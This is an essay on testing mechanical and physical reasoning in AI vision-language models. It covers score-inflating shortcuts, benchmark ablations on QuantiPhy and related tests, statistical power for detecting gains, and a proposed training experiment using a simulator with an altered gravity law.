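A model can score higher on a mechanics test without knowing any more mechanics. For example, a test question might show a plank resting on a trestle at its midpoint, with a 12 kg sack 0.5 m to the left of the trestle and a 5 kg bucket 1 m to the right. The model has to say which side goes down, or whether the plank balances. Mass times distance is 12 × 0.5 = 6 on the left and 5 × 1 = 5 on the right, so the left side goes down. A model could get this right, or start getting it right after training, for several reasons unrelated to torque.

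### Other explanations for a better score

The model may have memorized the question. If the question comes from a published worksheet, the answer may have been in the training data. Changing the numbers helps, and so does using an exam written after the model was released.

A model that scores higher after training may have become better at reading pictures rather than at mechanics. A model that misreads the bucket's label as 15 kg will wrongly choose the right-hand side, even if it understands torque. Training that improves its reading of labels will raise its score. Asking the same question in words shows whether the picture was the problem.

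A model could also answer this question correctly by always picking the heavier load. That shortcut fails if the bucket moves out to 1.4 m, because the bucket's side then has the larger turning effect, 7 against 6, even though the bucket is lighter. A test needs questions like this, where the shortcut and the law give different answers, just as Robertson and Wolff needed pulley systems that a model could not solve by counting pulleys.

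Shortcuts can also come from how researchers choose the answers. Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026), in *InfiniteWorld*, asked models to estimate quantities from simulated videos, such as the height of one bounce divided by the height of the bounce before. Giving the same number for every question of a given type, such as 0.25 for the bounces, scored 58.4 percent, higher than any of the six models they compared it with, even though the models had the video. The researchers chose these numbers after looking at the answers, so nobody could have applied this rule without seeing them, but a model trained on thousands of similar questions could learn it.

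Better arithmetic can raise a score too. To balance the plank, the bucket must sit at 12 × 0.5 / 5 = 1.2 m. A model that writes down this calculation but gets 1.02 has the mechanics right and the arithmetic wrong. Researchers can give every model a calculator, or grade the equation separately from the final number.

Finally, the answer format can affect the score. A marking program that expects "A" may reject "left", and some models favour certain options. Zhang and colleagues asked about each of 3,382 videos twice, with the same four options in a different order, and Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer for about a third of them. In a yes-or-no task, GPT-5.4 Mini nearly always answered "no" when it had no video. It was right on at least 97 percent of the questions where the correct answer was "no" and 1.6 percent of those where it was "yes", so a test made up mostly of the first kind would have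 given it a high score.

### Measuring a car from a video

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, test whether models use what they see or fall back on what they remember. Their 3,355 questions ask for the size, speed or acceleration of an object in a short video. A video alone can't show whether a car is a toy or full size, so each question supplies one real measurement. Dividing it by the same measurement in pixels gives the scale

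$$\gamma = \frac{S_{\text{real}}}{S_{\text{pixels}}}$$

and multiplying any other length, speed or acceleration in pixels by $\gamma$ gives its real value. (For objects that move towards or away from the camera, the question also supplies distances.)

In a worked example in the supplement to *QuantiPhy*, GPT-5.1 used a yellow car's length to calculate its width. The car is 5.67 m long and spans 135 pixels, so each pixel represents 0.042 m. It is 58 pixels wide, or 2.44 m, and the true width is 2.43 m. GPT-5.1 also estimated the car's speed at 5.2 m/s, close to the true 5.07 m/s.

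Answers earn partial credit, a tenth of a point for each of ten error limits they stay under, from 90 percent down to 5. An answer half the true size still earns 0.4. Li and colleagues give stricter limits on the project's website, but the published examples fit the limits given here. GPT-5.1 had the best average of the 21 models, 53.1 percent, while people averaged 55.6. More recently, in *SceneRuler*, He, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured 62.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon on 158 of the questions. People judge by eye and can't count pixels, so beating their score is a fairly low bar.

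To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues took 161 questions and either removed the video or multiplied the supplied measurement by a factor between 0.001 and 700. For example, if a question gives a car's length as 5,670 m, the correct width becomes 2,430 m.

| Model | Video, true measurement | No video | Video, false measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
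| GPT-5.1 | 56.1% | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1% | 37.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 50.8% | 29.6% |

Three of these models kept at least two-thirds of their score when they weren't shown the video, which they couldn't have done by measuring the car. GPT-5.1 guessed that the car was 1.8 m wide, a typical width for a car, and scored 0.7. Its guess of 12 m/s for the speed scored zero. GPT-5 scored higher without the video than with it, which suggests that it had trouble processing video at all.

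Li and colleagues overstate what the false measurements show when they conclude that the models mostly memorise instead of reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B kept about two-thirds of its score. The measurements were also changed at least fivefold, and a model can reasonably doubt that a car is five kilometres long. A high score on a changed question doesn't prove that the model looked at the video either. When GPT-5.1 was given a length of 5,670 m, it answered that the car was 2,268 m wide, exactly 0.4 times its length, and scored 0.9. It had used a typical ratio of width to length instead of measuring.

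A simulated basketball is a clearer example, because nothing in the question is absurd. The ball accelerates at about 1.2 metres per second squared at the moment in question, but GPT-5.1 answered 9.8, the usual value for gravity. When asked for the speed at 1.5 seconds, it multiplied 9.8 by 1.5 and got 14.7 metres per second, but the true speed was about 1.0.

QuantiPhy has no questions about rotation or forces, so a perfect score would show that a model can measure motion but not that it understands why things move. But the same method would work for the plank. Researchers could remove the picture, or state that the sack weighs 8 kg, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

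### Supplying what the model may have missed

When a model gets a gear question wrong, researchers can give it one piece of the solution and ask again. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did this with MIRA, a set of 546 picture problems. Each model tried every problem three times: with the picture alone, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with extra drawings of the intermediate steps.

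The gear problems show gears joined by meshing teeth or belts, and the model must predict where an arrow on the last gear will point after the first gear turns slightly. Meshing teeth reverse the direction, an ordinary belt keeps it, and a crossed belt reverses it. If gear A turns clockwise and meshes with B, an ordinary belt joins B to C, and a crossed belt joins C to D, then the two reversals make D turn clockwise too. A model that improves when given these rules was missing them, while one that improves when given a drawing with each gear's direction marked had trouble following the motion.

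Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the drawings seem to have helped on the gear problems. Fifteen commercial models averaged 28 percent with the picture alone, 25 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 18 percent with the drawings. Eleven of the fifteen did worse with the drawings than with the picture alone. Zhou and colleagues also tried a hint that stated the rules, but they report its effect only for the wider group of tasks that includes gears, where the average rose from 15.2 to 15.3 percent.

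These results give little evidence about why the models failed. There were only about 20 gear problems, and the published example has two parts with two possible answers each. If a model must get both parts right, guessing would score 25 percent on average, so the models may have been guessing throughout.

Drawings raised GPT-5's score on the billiards problems from 24 to 86 percent. But if a drawing traces the ball's path to the pocket, the model only has to read off the pocket's number, so the higher score doesn't prove that it can reason about bounces once it sees them. A fair aid describes what the picture shows and leaves the mechanics to the model. For the gear problems, this would be a written list of which gears mesh and which belts cross.

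With video, researchers can use a separate program to take measurements. He et al. had GPT-6.1 list the objects in a scene and name the law that governs each stretch of motion, such as free fall or rolling. A fitting program then estimated the sizes and speeds, and GPT-6.1 answered with access to these results. It scored 70.9 percent on the QuantiPhy questions. The main comparison has no score for GPT-6.1 without the program, so it's unclear how much the program helped. *Quantitative Motion Memory* (2026) gives clearer evidence that measuring is a bottleneck. On some questions about people's movements, the two smallest models, when given measurements, did better than the strongest model without them.

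### New machines, altered laws and changed parts

A model that has learned how gears, drums and pulleys work should predict how a machine that combines them will move, even if that machine was not in its training data. Suppose a 12-tooth gear drives a 36-tooth gear, which is fixed to a drum with a radius of 5 cm. A rope runs from the drum, under a pulley that carries the load, and up to a beam, where it is tied. Three turns of the small gear turn the drum once. This winds in 2π × 5 = 31.4 cm of rope, and the load rises half as far, 15.7 cm.

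Researchers should also test the three steps separately. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get the whole machine right about 73 percent of the time. A score of 40 percent would mean the model can do the individual steps but has trouble connecting them.

Changing the physics in a question, such as the strength of gravity, can make a remembered answer wrong. On the Moon, gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a sack dropped from 1.25 m lands after 1.24 seconds instead of 0.51. But a loaded plank that tips to the left on Earth also tips to the left on the Moon, because weaker gravity reduces the turning force on both sides by the same proportion. A test should include questions where the answer changes and questions where it doesn't, or a model could do well by changing every answer.

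When a question states the new gravity, a model can easily put it into a formula. Zhang and colleagues instead show the change in a video. They change the direction or strength of gravity, the friction, the bounciness or the air resistance, or add a sideways force. The model must choose what changed from four options, one of which is that nothing did. They ask the same question with and without the video, so any improvement must come from the video.

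On scenes with an altered physical law, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered that nothing had changed in 94.8 percent of cases without the video and 63.7 percent with it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that rate fell from 44.3 percent without the video to 10.1 percent with it, and the model correctly identified the change in 59.1 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So relying on familiar physics is not a fixed limitation of such models. Shuffling the frames cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score from 55.9 to 43.8 percent, which shows that it used the motion as well as the look of the scenes.

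A model might also understand an altered law but be unable to express the unfamiliar result. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests image generators for this with three prompts. The first follows the real law, the second changes the law and describes the result, and the third changes the law but leaves the generator to work out the result. A generator that fails only on the third can draw the unfamiliar result when it is described, so an inability to draw it doesn't explain the failure.

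Researchers can also change one part of a machine and ask what else changes. Doubling the radius of the winch's drum doubles the height the load rises, while painting the drum red doesn't affect it. A model should get credit only if it predicts both results correctly. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tests video generators this way on 2,832 altered scenes. In each one, the researchers deleted, moved or resized one object or changed its mass, then ran the simulation again. Changing the mass is especially useful because the opening frame stays the same, so a generator can't get the answer from how the scene looks.

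All of these tests can be run in a simulator, where a model that has learned the simulator's mistakes would pass them, so researchers should also test predictions on a physical rig. Lifting 10 kg with a frictionless pulley system that has a mechanical advantage of 2 takes 49 newtons, but a spring scale on a real rig might read 55 because of friction in the pulleys. Researchers should record the model's prediction before lifting the load, then repeat the lift to see how much the reading varies. They should include some rigs where friction or bending changes the result, since otherwise the measurements will only match the textbook answer.

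QuantiPhy includes some real measurements. Li and colleagues filmed falling, sliding, swinging and bouncing objects with several cameras and reconstructed the motion. But the models in their test only have to measure what has already happened.

### How many questions a test needs

Many of the gains in this field are too small for the tests that measured them. Prabhudesai and colleagues used 77 olympiad questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

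$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 20 percent on 77 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the model could easily score 15 or 25 percent on another 77 questions of the same difficulty. The 95 percent margin is roughly twice the standard error, which means the model's true accuracy could be from about 11 to 29 percent.

Suppose training really does raise a model from 20 to 25 percent, and researchers test the model before and after on two separate sets of questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, each set needs

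$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

questions. With 77 in each set, they could reliably detect only a gain of about 20 points.

Using the same questions before and after is more efficient, because an easy question is easy both times. What matters then is the share of questions that training fixes, $b$, and the share that it breaks, $c$:

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left(b + c - (b-c)^2\right)}{(b-c)^2}$$

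If training fixes 10 percent of the answers and breaks 5 percent, about 460 questions are enough. If it fixes 20 percent and breaks 15, the gain is still 5 points, but the test needs 1,090 questions, as many as it would without pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that using the same questions usually cuts the variance of the difference by about half, which would bring the number needed to about 550. Having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further.

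McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, looks only at the questions whose result changed. With $F$ questions fixed and $B$ broken, it computes

$$z = \frac{F - B}{\sqrt{F + B}}$$

and a value above 1.96 is unlikely to be chance. For the model in *PhysEvolve*, this gives only 1.4 on PhysBench as a whole but 3.6 on throwing questions, where it gained 69 answers and lost 33. That remains convincing even after allowing for the number of question types the researchers could have picked out.

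These formulas assume that the questions are independent. QuantiPhy has about six questions per video, and a model that misjudges the scale of a scene may get all six wrong. If results within a video have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,355 questions carry as much information as about 1,360 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for related answers can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Training also varies from run to run, and measuring that variation requires training the model more than once, however many test questions there are.

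### A proposal for a direct test

Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed here. Copies of one open-weight vision-language model are divided into four groups. One group gets no further training. The other three train by reinforcement learning with the same computing power, one on mathematics problems, one on questions from a correct simulator, and one on questions from a simulator with a false physical law. Each trained group has at least three copies, so researchers can see how much the results vary between runs.

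In the false simulator, the pull of gravity could grow with the square of an object's mass, so heavy things would fall faster than light ones. The questions would look the same as those from the correct simulator and take as many steps to solve, but many answers would differ. To balance the 12 kg sack, the 5 kg bucket would have to be 2.88 m from the pivot instead of 1.2 m, because 12² × 0.5 = 5² × 2.88. If a model gives 2.88 m for an ordinary plank, it must have learned the rule from the simulator.

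At the start, the model would fail nearly every question that depends on the false law, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. All three trained groups should therefore start with the same number of worked examples in their own subject. The correct simulator's questions should also be filtered to remove those a model can answer with shortcuts, and the false simulator should use matching scenes.

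The researchers would then test every copy on about 600 written problems, photographs of similar mechanisms, and 50 real devices. Fifty devices are enough to detect a 20-point gain if training corrects 25 percent of the predictions and makes 5 percent wrong that were right before. The tests would include new combinations of parts, changes to single parts, and questions with altered physical laws. Every copy would have a calculator and the same limit on the length of its reasoning. In a final round, each copy could also write and run its own simulations.

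The four views on where mechanical competence comes from predict different results.

| View | Written problems | Photographs and real devices | With a simulator to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators supply what text lacks | Correct simulation clearly beats mathematics | It still does | Training still helps with setting up the scene |
| Text and images already teach mechanics | Correct simulation and mathematics about equal | About equal | About equal |
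| Passive data is not enough | Correct simulation may win | No group gains much | Scenes from photographs still go wrong |
| A model can run a simulation | Small differences | Small differences | The untrained model beats trained ones that have no simulator |

The written problems alone can't separate the first view from the third, so the test also needs the photographs and devices. The false law helps separate the first view from the second. If simulators teach models new mechanics, the false-law group should apply the false law to ordinary problems. If models already know mechanics from text, that group should apply it only to questions worded like its training and use Newton's laws elsewhere. If the false-law group improves on real problems as much as the correct-simulation group, the gain came from practice with long problems, not from the physics.

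People who think a model must act to learn would want a fifth group that moves objects in the correct simulator and sees the result of each move. They would expect that group to do best on the real devices.

A tie between mathematics and correct simulation would be hard to interpret, because the test might have been too weak to find a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes precautions that would help. Before the experiment, the researchers should decide how small a difference counts as none. They should test the same copy twice to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. They should also train one copy on problems very similar to the test. If even that copy shows no gain, the test can't settle the question.
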